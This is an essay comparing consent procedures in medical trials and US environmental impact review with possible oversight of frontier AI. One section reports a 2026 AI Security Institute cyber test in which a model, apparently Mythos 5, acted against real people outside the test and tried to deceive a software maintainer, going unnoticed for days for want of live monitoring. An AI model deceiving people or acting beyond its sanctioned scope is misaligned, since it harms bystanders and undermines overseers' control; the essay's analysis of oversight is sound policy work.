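Medical researchers sometimes have to test a treatment on people they cannot ask, such as a driver knocked unconscious in a crash. Others test measures that affect a whole town at once, so no resident can opt out. Researchers have had decades to work out who may refuse in these situations, and their trials show how well the substitutes for a person's own consent work.

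### Who can refuse

People often use the word "consent" for four different procedures.

| Procedure | Who answers | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | The patient or volunteer | Keeps that person out of the study, which carries on with others |
| Community consultation | Residents, patients' groups and others whom the researchers approach | Nothing by itself, though the ethics board hears about it |
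| Leaders' permission | A village head, tribal council or hospital director | Keeps the whole group out, including members who wanted to join |
| Ethics board approval | A committee that reviews the study before it starts | Stops the study at the institutions the board covers |

Only the patient or volunteer in the first row is consenting to their own risk. A village head who signs a form may have consulted everyone in the village or no one. An ethics board (called an institutional review board in the United States) can block a trial, but the trial's participants do not choose the board's members. American rules require at least one member from outside the institution and at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. These two seats, which one person can fill, are the closest the public comes to being represented on the board.

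So where a whole group can refuse, its leaders or a board usually hold that power. Community consultation sounds the most democratic of the four, but it gives a refusal the least weight.

### The American rule for emergency trials

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, allowed some emergency trials to enrol patients without anyone's permission. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls this a "narrow exception". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics board may approve such a trial only if it finds that the trial meets these conditions:

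1. The patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to learn what works.
2. The patients are too ill to consent, the treatment must start before a legal representative could decide for them, and there is no reasonable way to tell in advance who will need it.
3. Taking part could directly benefit the patient. Animal and other earlier studies must support that hope, and the risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and the standard treatment.
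4. The researchers could not practicably run the trial if they had to get consent.
5. The researchers work out how long they have before the treatment would come too late, and commit themselves to trying to reach a legal representative in that time.
6. The board has approved a consent form and a procedure for the cases where someone can be asked after all.

The third condition provides much of the moral justification because it ensures that the person who bears the risk is also the one who may gain from it. This comes close to Hansson's demand that a system of risk-taking work to each exposed person's advantage.

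Before the trial, the researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and where the patients will come from, and publicly disclose their plans, the risks and the expected benefits. An independent committee must monitor the data while the trial runs. Afterwards, the researchers must publish the results and describe who took part. If they cannot find a patient's legal representative in time, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects to the patient taking part.

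The rule does not mention opting out in advance, but many trials offer it, usually through a bracelet that tells ambulance crews not to enrol the wearer. This protects only someone who has heard of the trial, has asked for the bracelet and is wearing it on the day of the accident. Researchers must tell enrolled patients or their relatives as early as feasible, who can then end the patient's participation without penalty, but this does not remove a drug already given. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* reports that in a pilot study of oestrogen for injured patients, the researchers took 6.55 days on average to tell patients or their representatives, and 51 days in the slowest case. They never reached anyone for three of the 50 patients, all three of whom had died.

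The ethics board makes the decision, and a doctor who has no other part in the trial must agree with its findings. The sponsor, which is the company or institution behind the trial, must also file a separate application with the FDA. If a board refuses, it must put its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them on to the FDA and to any other board considering a substantially equivalent trial. This makes it harder for a sponsor to seek a more lenient board without revealing the refusal, although the next board may still approve the trial.

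### How many people the consultations reach

Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, reviewed nearly 16,000 pages of FDA files covering two decades of these trials. The files included surveys for 27 of the 41 trials, with answers from 42,448 people. The smallest set held six responses and the largest 7,453.

Approval depended heavily on the question. While 86.5% of respondents said the trial could take place in their community, 73.0% were willing to be enrolled themselves, 68.6% would accept a relative's enrollment, and only 58.4% approved of research without consent in principle. A research team can therefore get a higher approval figure by asking about the community, although different surveys asked different questions, so these percentages do not all describe the same people. The FDA has never said what level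 of approval is high enough, or how much weight a board should give to the surveys.

The surveys also underrepresented groups likely to be enrolled in a trial. Feldman and colleagues report that African Americans made up 29.3% of patients enrolled at US sites, where race was known, but only 16.7% of the Americans surveyed. Men were 65.6% of patients but 42.9% of respondents. Survey groups with larger shares of Black and male respondents approved less often, so the overall figures probably overstate support among those who bear the risk.

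*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful consultation for a trial that compared two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, in 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. At six hospitals, staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. Another 156 people came to town halls, and small moderated discussions drew 82 people, most of whom had been critically ill or had a family member who had. In the survey, 92% "agreed with or were indifferent to" the trial's lack of consent, but because that figure combines the two groups, it is unclear how many agreed.

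Public disclosure reached more people and asked less of them. The trial's social media advertisements drew 1.2 million views. At the five hospitals that reported clicks, about 1.4% of views led to a click. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar campaign, run from one centre on behalf of 52 trial sites. Its advertisements reached 11.8 million people, and 17,206 of them, or roughly one in 690, completed a survey.

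Advertisements can reach a large audience without reaching the people who later become patients. After a trial of giving plasma to injured patients in air ambulances, researchers interviewed 93 patients and people who had spoken for patients. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports that none of them had learned of the trial through its public disclosure or knew about the opt-out. While 88.2% agreed with the enrolment without consent, 8.6% (eight people) would have opted out if they had known they could.

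Nobody seems to have counted how often these consultations change or stop a trial. In the sedative trial, Lewis and colleagues write that comments from the small discussions led the team to revise documents for patients, the way it explained the trial, and the training of the staff who approached families. The team did not change the comparison of the two drugs. It also gave six patients full votes on the trial's steering committee. The federal rule does not require this, and it gives patients much more power than a town hall does.

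Consultation could also deter researchers from proposing some trials, an effect that a count of altered trials would miss. The review *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* describes the assumption that researchers who must face the public will not propose trials they expect it to dislike. This assumption is reasonable but hard to check, because researchers file no application for a trial they decide not to propose. They also do not have to show that a consultation succeeded.

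### A blood substitute in the ambulance and the hospital

The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin, tested how narrow the exception was. Few American ambulances carried donated blood in the mid-2000s, so crews usually gave bleeding patients salt solution, which restores blood volume but carries no oxygen. The manufacturer, Northfield Laboratories, ran a trial at 29 US trauma centres that randomly assigned patients in shock to receive either PolyHeme or salt solution on the way to hospital. Up to that point, the trial fitted the rule well, since the patients could not consent and the existing treatment was poor.

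The difficulty began when patients reached hospital. The comparison group then received donated blood, while the PolyHeme group continued to receive the substitute, up to six units in the first 12 hours after injury, before doctors turned to blood. Half of the patients reached hospital within 26 minutes, so an accepted treatment was available for most of the experimental period. In 2006 the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in an open letter to ethics boards that this stage failed the rule's first condition, because blood is a satisfactory treatment for blood loss. The trial's defenders answered that donated blood has its own dangers, and that the trial had to show how patients would fare where no blood was available.

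The investigators published the results for the trial's 714 patients in 2009. Within 30 days, 13.4% of those assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could have arisen by chance, so the trial did not establish that PolyHeme either caused or prevented deaths, and the FDA refused to approve it.

The community consultation for this trial was extensive. Feldman and colleagues count 500 randomly chosen respondents and 2,493 others recruited wherever the researchers could find them. But the disputed part of the protocol concerned the hospital stage, and a person answering a short survey was unlikely to notice it. Ethics boards were responsible for catching it, and boards across the country approved the trial. People can judge whether they mind being experimented on without consent much better than they can judge whether a protocol meets a legal condition,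 so they depend on specialists who are willing to reject one that doesn't.

### Trials on whole villages and hospitals

Some trials, called cluster trials, randomise groups instead of individuals. Researchers may assign some hospitals to a new cleaning routine and others to the old one, or treat the water supply in half of a district's villages. These trials are a clear case of the consent problem, because villagers cannot easily avoid the treated water, even if they refuse to answer the researchers' questions.

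The Ottawa Statement, which an international group of researchers and ethicists published in 2012, is the main set of ethical guidelines for cluster trials. It counts anyone the experiment acts on as a research participant, including people whose surroundings the researchers deliberately change. It also distinguishes two permissions that researchers had often treated as one. If a trial substantially affects the group's interests and someone has legitimate authority to decide for the group, such as a mayor or hospital director, the researchers should get that person's permission. But the leader cannot consent for the members, so the researchers still need each participant's own consent.

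An ethics committee may waive individual consent only when the trial would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of ordinary life. A new cleaning routine might qualify. If an intervention could seriously hurt villagers and none of them can avoid it, the committee cannot waive consent and the researchers cannot get it from everyone, so on a strict reading they should not run the trial. Under the guidelines, researchers cannot make up for a large risk by consulting the community better. This is stricter than the emergency rule, which allows serious risks, but only for patients who are already in mortal danger and may benefit.

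### The Havasupai blood samples

Individual consent can fail to protect a group. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from about 200 members of the Havasupai, a small Native American people living in the Grand Canyon who had high rates of diabetes and wanted to know why. Each donor signed a form that broadly covered research on behavioural and medical disorders, but the donors understood the project to be about diabetes.

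Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. A Havasupai student learned of the other uses at a university presentation in 2003, and the tribe and some of its members sued. In 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood.

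The schizophrenia and inbreeding studies described the tribe as a whole, including members who had never given blood and whom no individual consent form could have covered. The tribe had a collective interest in what researchers published about it. To protect that interest, researchers would have had to ask a leader or council for permission again for each new purpose. The same problem would arise if a developer asked the public to accept an AI model for medical research and later sold access to it for something else.

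### Releasing mosquitoes

Mosquito releases are perhaps the closest thing in health research to deploying a new technology, because nobody in the release area can opt out and the mosquitoes may remain after the project ends.

The World Mosquito Program breeds mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to pass on dengue. In its trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, researchers divided an area of about 300,000 people into 24 clusters and released the mosquitoes in 12 chosen at random. Dengue was 77% less frequent among people in the treated clusters. After a long publicity campaign, the researchers obtained written consent to the releases from the leaders of 37 urban villages. Patients who gave blood and information at clinics gave their own written consent. Residents could refuse to keep a container of mosquito eggs, but mosquitoes from their neighbours' containers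 would still fly in.

Leaders' permission worked acceptably there, partly because the risk was low and the people bearing it stood to benefit a lot. It is less reassuring when a leader is unpopular or could gain from the project. In the Florida Keys, by contrast, residents voted on a mosquito release.

In Burkina Faso, a research consortium called Target Malaria collected nearly every kind of approval but still lost its project. Its local team had worked there since 2012. In 2025 it planned to release male mosquitoes modified to father mostly sons, as a step towards reducing the number of females, the only ones that bite and spread malaria. These mosquitoes carried no gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, so the alteration was expected to die out.

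Target Malaria says it had a biosafety authorisation dated 11 July 2025, a favourable environmental decision dated 15 July, approval from the health research ethics committee, and the agreement of the communities at its field sites. It made one small release of mosquitoes on 11 August. A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation ended the project throughout Burkina Faso. The ministry supervises the biosafety agency that had authorised the release six weeks earlier. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that officials sealed the buildings holding the mosquitoes and said all remaining samples would be destroyed.

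Opponents dispute that the villages had freely agreed. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified organisms, alleges intimidation, false promises and divided communities in a press release. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. To choose between them, a reader would need to know how the villages gave their agreement and how many residents objected, and the consortium explains neither in its notice.

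The shutdown is also hard to read as a public veto. Campaigners celebrated it as a defence of the country's "health sovereignty", according to Semafor, which links it to anti-Western feeling under a military government. The project's main funder was the Gates Foundation, and AFP, in EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025), called Target Malaria the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's rulers. A government the villagers had not elected either overruled their agreement or ended a project they had not agreed to, a week after the mosquitoes were released. In either case, the people living at the release site did not make the final decision.

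### A bystander in an AI test

In July 2026 an experiment on AI models drew in people who did not know it was taking place. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of several models that had access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and tried unsuccessfully to deceive its maintainer. AISI's October report on the incident (2026) describes the people targeted as "not involved in the evaluation" and says that no real-world harm resulted.

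The maintainer was not a research subject in the usual sense, because the institute was studying the models. Research ethicists use the term "bystander" for someone a study puts at risk without enrolling, such as the flatmate of a volunteer whom researchers have deliberately infected with flu. Research regulations mainly cover participants, but several ordinary research duties also apply to bystanders.

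Prior review is the most important of them. A board would have asked who outside the laboratory might get hurt, and whether the test needed to expose them. AISI had weighed the risk of internet access with earlier models and accepted it, but concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A medical board approves a trial for a limited period and then reviews it again, partly so that an approval does not stand after the facts behind it have changed.

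The institute was better at stopping the test runs than at monitoring them. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not catch them until 28 July because nobody had built a monitor to follow the test as it ran. Staff then ended every run within an hour. They later told the affected users of GitHub, which hosted the project. They also contacted other affected parties and published an account in early August. These steps match the emergency rule's duty to inform people as soon as feasible. The institute also planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

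Nobody could have asked the maintainer in advance, because nobody knew whom a model would target. The emergency rule covers patients whom researchers cannot identify beforehand, but it does not extend to this case. Patients enrolled under the rule may benefit directly, whereas the maintainer stood to gain only what everybody gains when a government institute discovers a danger early. Researchers must also show that they could not practicably do the work any other way, and most of the institute's work did not depend on exposing strangers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and that by the start of October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

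### What carries over to frontier AI

A developer could adopt much of this practice now. Before a large training run or a release, it could submit its plan to a board that has the power to refuse and must record its reasons. Outside evaluators already examine models, but only as advisers. The American emergency rule also requires that the next board to review a project be told of any earlier refusal, which for AI might mean telling regulators in other countries.

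Medical trials also separate the people who run an experiment from the people who watch its results. A data monitoring committee can see during a trial whether one group is dying faster, and it usually works with stopping limits that the researchers set before the first patient enrolled. Setting the limits early matters because the team will later have money and reputation at stake in continuing. An AI developer could do the same by stating in advance which test result or incident would make it halt training or withdraw a model, and letting someone outside the company decide whether it had occurred.

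This kind of consultation is poorly suited to frontier AI, and only partly because of the usual objection that consent does not extend to groups. Each emergency trial has a catchment area, so researchers know roughly which community to consult, but a frontier model has none. The sedative trial compared drugs that millions of patients had already received, so researchers could tell respondents what each was likely to do. Nobody can give them comparable figures for a model that does not exist yet. People can also opt out of an emergency trial by wearing a bracelet, but they have no similar way to opt out of a cyberattack on the local hospital.

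Frontier AI also doesn't meet the condition that makes emergency research without consent defensible. A trauma patient enrolled in such a trial already faces death, and the treatment is meant to prevent it. Most people exposed to frontier AI face no such danger until someone builds the model.

Public disclosure depends least on knowing who is exposed, because a developer can publish what it intends to build and what could go wrong, and later report what did go wrong, without having a list of names.

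## Environmental impact statements and the duty to disclose risks

Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to publish the likely harms of large projects before approving them, even when nobody can list the people who might suffer. They do this in an environmental impact statement, which also compares the project with alternatives and discusses ways to reduce the damage. Traditionally, an agency publishes a draft, invites comments, and answers them in the final version. It may then approve the project despite the harms it has disclosed.

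An impact statement therefore gives people less power than a consent requirement would. If a farmer writes in to oppose a dam, the agency owes her an answer, but her objection does not stop the dam. An impact statement also differs from a safety standard, which forbids any project that exceeds some limit on harm. The Endangered Species Act sets such a limit by requiring agencies to ensure that nothing they authorise is likely to jeopardise a protected species. The rules on impact statements let an agency cause serious harm as long as it describes the harm candidly, though it may have to defend itself in court if it leaves the harm out.

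The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) governs environmental impact statements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, finishing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies permission for a project, though an agency may need the review before it can give permission under another law.

### From application to lawsuit

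In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The dispute that followed, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), went through every stage of the process:

1. **Trigger.** NEPA applies to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The company was private, but it needed a permit from the US Forest Service, and issuing that permit was a federal action. An agency unsure whether the effects will be significant writes a shorter environmental assessment, and then either prepares a full statement or issues a "finding of no significant impact". Agencies also list routine actions, called categorical exclusions, that need neither document.
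2. **Scoping.** The agency announces that it will prepare a statement and asks which effects and alternatives it should study.
3. **Draft.** The Forest Service circulated its draft in 1982. The study compared five levels of development, from none at all to 16 lifts serving 10,500 skiers at a time.
4. **Comments.** Critics of the draft included the state's game department, a residents' group and Friends of the Earth.
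5. **Final statement.** The agency had to discuss any responsible opposing view that the draft had neglected, and give its response. The final study ran to almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. It warned that as the valley filled with houses, smoke from stoves and fireplaces would push the air below state standards unless somebody acted.
6. **Decision.** The agency chooses and explains its choice. The Forest Service decided to issue the permit.
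7. **Lawsuit.** Groups opposed to the resort sued. NEPA contains no broad right to sue, so most challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on federal decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. They commonly argue that the agency prepared no document, misjudged how serious the effects were, or ignored relevant comments. The judge asks whether the agency's analysis was reasonable and supported by evidence, and leaves the merits of the project to the agency.

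An appeals court sided with the resort's opponents, ruling that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could issue the permit. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had to discuss ways to reduce the harm in reasonable detail, but it did not have to adopt any of them, and it could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the entire local mule deer herd to be lost.

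The Court had a practical reason for this. Most of the damage to the deer and the air would come from houses on private land, which the county and state regulated. Publishing the study warned those governments in time to plan for it. The county, the state and two federal agencies later signed an agreement to reduce the harm, but the appeals court thought it too vague to guarantee anything. Disclosure had informed the bodies that could act without requiring them to do so. Nobody ever built the ski resort, though no court had ruled that it would do too much damage.

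### How long reviews take and how often they end in court

Very few projects go through all seven steps. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited official estimates that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full impact statements. Full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5, according to a 2020 count by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend.

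Lawsuits add to the delay. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024), whose Republican majority wanted to shorten the process, put the average time to resolve a lawsuit over an impact statement at 4.2 years. The challengers usually lose. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, lists 32 NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025. Agencies won 71% of the substantive cases, or 81% if partial victories count. NAEP's figures leave out disputes that ended in the lower courts.

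There is no official national count of how often comments change a project. In *Robertson* the Supreme Court called the procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision" but gave no figures. A count would also be hard to interpret, since an agency may change a plan because of its own staff's findings, or design a project cautiously from the start because it knows critics will read the statement.

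### Two rules for unlikely catastrophes

The effects of a ski resort are fairly predictable, but agencies also approve projects that could go disastrously wrong in ways nobody can measure. From 1978, a federal "worst case" rule covered these projects. If an agency lacked relevant information and could not get it at a reasonable cost, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was.

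The Council on Environmental Quality replaced the rule in 1986. Agencies now had to state what information was missing, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence rather than pure conjecture. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court accepted the change. It acknowledged that the old rule had been more demanding in some respects, but thought the new one would avoid distorting decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

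Both rules have a weakness. Under the older rule, a project's opponents can always imagine something worse, and the agency's staff must then write about it. The 1986 rule gives little space to a danger that scientists cannot yet measure, although it may be the one people most need to know about. Loss of human control over an AI model is such a danger, because there is no generally accepted method for estimating its probability. An agency following the 1986 rule could report that fact and say little more, while the older rule would require it to describe how control might be lost and how likely it thought this was. A rule for AI could instead require disclosure of the range of expert estimates and the reasons behind them, so that readers see both Häggström's double-digit probability of extinction and the arguments of people who think it far too high.

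### Fear of a nuclear accident

In 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other was shut for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether it could restart. A residents' association argued that restarting it would severely damage the psychological health of people nearby, and that NEPA required the commission to study this harm.

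The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It held that NEPA covers only effects with a close causal link to a change in the physical environment, such as the plant's release of warm water into a river. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, and a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". The Court added that people should take their disagreements with policy to the political process.

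The ruling did not excuse agencies from studying accidents. In a footnote, the Court called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case", and the commission had already examined several possible ones. The Court also imagined a health department making rules so strict that many hospitals closed and patients died. Those deaths would not be environmental effects, because no change in the physical environment would have caused them. By the same logic, NEPA would not cover a million jobs lost to an AI model, or a cyberattack that forced a hospital to cancel operations.

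### Engineered bacteria in a potato field

Congress had new technology in mind when it passed NEPA. A Senate report of the time described technological power as "far outstripping man's capacity to understand and ability to control its impact". The D.C. Circuit quoted that passage in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a ruling on what would have been the first release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment.

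Certain bacteria that live on plants trigger frost. Two scientists at Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, altered some so that they no longer did this, hoping they would displace the natural ones and protect crops. In 1982 they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research at their university, for permission to apply the altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans. NIH invited public comments and received none. Its expert committee supported the plan by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. When the scientists came back with one test site instead of six, the committee voted 19–0 in favour. Experts had made the plan more cautious without any help from the public.

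Three public interest groups and two individuals then sued. Their best evidence was how little NIH had written about the chance that the bacteria would spread, a danger NIH itself had identified in a 1976 impact statement. Only one sentence in the record of the Berkeley review dealt with it, and that sentence was taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. It stated that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The court kept the experiment on hold until NIH assessed that question properly, but it lifted a lower court's ban on approving other releases.

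The judges did not need an estimate of the probability to reach this decision. They cited a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk" and ruled that an agency could not simply state that the effects were unknown. They also rejected the university's argument that NEPA bound only federal agencies. Since the experiment could not lawfully go ahead without NIH's approval, a court could stop the university too.

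In June 1984 a federal court had ruled that NIH could review private companies' proposals for similar releases but did not have to, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. One company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, still needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency under the federal pesticide law for its own bacteria test. The same campaigners challenged the permit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). They lost because the court found that the agency had complied with the pesticide law, according to ELR's summary of the case. The company carried out its test in 1987.

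### The Large Hadron Collider

The most extreme harm anyone has tried to bring under NEPA is the destruction of the Earth. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a science writer, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) lists their three fears: a runaway reaction that would turn the planet into a lump of exotic matter called a "strangelet", a tiny black hole that would swallow it, and a reaction set off by a hypothetical particle called a magnetic monopole. They wanted an impact statement before the machine started. The US government replied with a safety review by CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider. The review had found no basis for concern.

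The court dismissed the case on 26 September without ruling on the physics. It found that the United States had too little financial involvement and control for the project to count as a "major Federal action". The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and earlier courts had found 10% too little. It also had no vote on CERN's council. CERN had switched the collider on earlier that month, and it had broken down after nine days, as Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) recounts.

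Wagner appealed and lost again. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle anyone to sue. It added that even if the Earth were destroyed, the missing impact statement would not have caused it, since CERN controlled the machine and an American ruling could not affect it.

The courts were probably right about the law, and physicists had good reasons to think the collider safe. But the case shows that the size of a possible harm plays no part in deciding whether NEPA applies. The claim that the collider threatened everyone on Earth failed on the question of who had paid for its magnets, while a federal permit for a ski resort had triggered a study of 75 species of wildlife. *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, in Scientific American, quotes Sancho, who thought the lawsuit had pressed CERN into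 carrying out a safety study. He was judging his own case, though, and CERN had already published one such study in 2003.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

NEPA has become much weaker in the past two years. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality moved to rescind its NEPA regulations, which had applied to the whole federal government since 1978. The regulations required agencies to seek comments on a draft and answer opposing views, and they included the 1986 rule on uncertain catastrophes. Agencies may keep such duties in their own procedures. A 2023 amendment to NEPA still requires them to ask for comments when they announce that they will prepare a statement, but inviting comments on what to study is much less demanding than answering criticism of a finished draft.

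The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. Opponents wanted the federal board that approved it to study the extra drilling and refining that would follow, but the Court held that the board did not have to examine those separate projects. Judges should treat an agency's review with "deference", according to the majority opinion quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). Under the ruling, an agency need not analyse effects that it has no authority to prevent, and a court that finds a flaw in the review need not cancel the approval, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*.

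On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which limits lawsuits over environmental reviews. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), challengers now have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, and only those who commented during the public comment period may do so. A court that finds a review flawed can send it back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, reported that clean-energy and fossil-fuel advocates both supported the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster.

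The *Heckler* case would probably fail under these rules. The court heard the campaigners because the issue was so important, even though they had not raised their objections while NIH was considering the experiment. Today that omission would bar them from suing. Even if they could sue, the court would return the assessment to NIH without halting the experiment, and the bacteria might be in the field before NIH corrected it. Returning an assessment is an adequate remedy when someone can still undo the harm, but a poor one for organisms that multiply or for an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to copy.

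### Rights for the public and for people across borders

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that covers many countries in Europe and Central Asia, gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, to take part in certain decisions, and to go to court if a government denies either. Participation must begin early, while all options are still open, and the government must take "due account" of the outcome and publish the reasons for its decision. People have these rights regardless of their citizenship or where they live. They can also complain to an international compliance committee, though it cannot overturn a national decision.

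The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers harm that crosses borders. A country planning a listed project, such as a nuclear power station or a large dam, must notify any country where the project is likely to do significant harm. It must also give people there the same opportunity to take part as its own residents. The notifying country's government still makes the final decision, as under NEPA.

When Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in 2013, it judged significant harm abroad unlikely and did not formally notify its neighbours. In 2016 the committee that oversees the Espoo Convention found that Britain had broken its obligations, because a severe accident, even if very improbable, could affect other countries. The seriousness of the possible harm helped decide who was entitled to notice, which is nearly the opposite of how the American courts treated the collider.

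Neither convention could be applied to frontier AI as it stands. The United States has not joined Aarhus, and it signed Espoo but never ratified it. Both deal with the environment, and neither lists AI models among the activities it covers. Espoo also relies on one government notifying a few others, whereas a frontier model could affect every country. But Espoo's basic rule, applied to AI, would give Kenyans and Indonesians a right they now lack to be told about the risk and to comment on the same terms as Americans.

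### Whether disclosure disciplines decisions

Supporters of impact statements argue that officials decide more carefully when they must write down the harms and critics can read them. Two groups disagree, for opposite reasons.

Some people think the statements change nothing. After *Robertson*, an agency can predict the loss of a whole deer herd and still approve the project, so the statement may become a formality that officials complete after making up their minds. Agencies' success in court is consistent with this view, but equally consistent with agencies having learned to write better reviews. *Heckler* is stronger evidence that disclosure can matter, because without the duty to write the risk down, nobody could have shown that NIH had given it only one borrowed sentence.

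The other group thinks that a few litigants can hold up projects that most people want. The litigants don't need to win in court, because investors may give up while they wait. Thirty-two appeals a year is a small number for a country the size of the United States, but it understates the burden. Agencies lengthen their reviews to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a single case can hold up a power line that millions of people would use. The litigants are also unelected and don't necessarily represent the people exposed to the harm, since anyone with a lawyer and a legally recognised injury can bring a case.

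Both criticisms can be true. NEPA gives opponents no power to refuse a project, but until this year it gave them considerable power to delay one. Delay is a crude substitute for refusal because its length depends on the quality of the paperwork and the speed of the courts, and hardly at all on how dangerous the project is. A wind farm and a coal mine with equally careless reviews can be delayed for the same length of time. The new law reduces the delay and adds nothing to replace it, so the first criticism will probably become more accurate and the second less.

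The California Environmental Quality Act, the state's version of the law, takes a middle course. An agency must adopt feasible ways to reduce a project's significant harms. If serious harms remain, it can approve the project only after stating in writing why the benefits outweigh them. Californians complain about delay at least as much as other Americans do, but their law requires agencies to reduce the harms they find when feasible.

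### Data centres and the models trained in them

NEPA can apply to AI when a developer or its supplier wants to build a data centre on federal land, or needs a federal permit to fill in a wetland. The review would cover matters such as water use, electricity and noise. Even these reviews are becoming rarer. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to presume that federal funding for less than half of a data centre's cost does not make the project a major federal action. According to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a page by the public lands campaign group More Than Just Parks, the December law would also fast-track data centres and make their permits harder to challenge.

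An environmental review of a data centre would not cover the models a developer trains there. Under the *Seven County* ruling, an agency that approves a power line or a water permit could treat those models as a separate project outside its authority. Neighbours might therefore learn how much noise the cooling fans will make, but not whether the models can hack into a bank.

A private training run doesn't trigger NEPA by itself, because a developer needs no federal permission to start one. The company that wanted to test frost bacteria was in a similar position until the pesticide law required it to get a permit.

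Government approval of models could trigger NEPA review, but current US arrangements almost certainly don't. The June 2026 executive order describes its testing framework as voluntary, so a developer can lawfully release a model without the government's approval. The export controls that briefly shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were legally binding, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law most NEPA challengers sue under.

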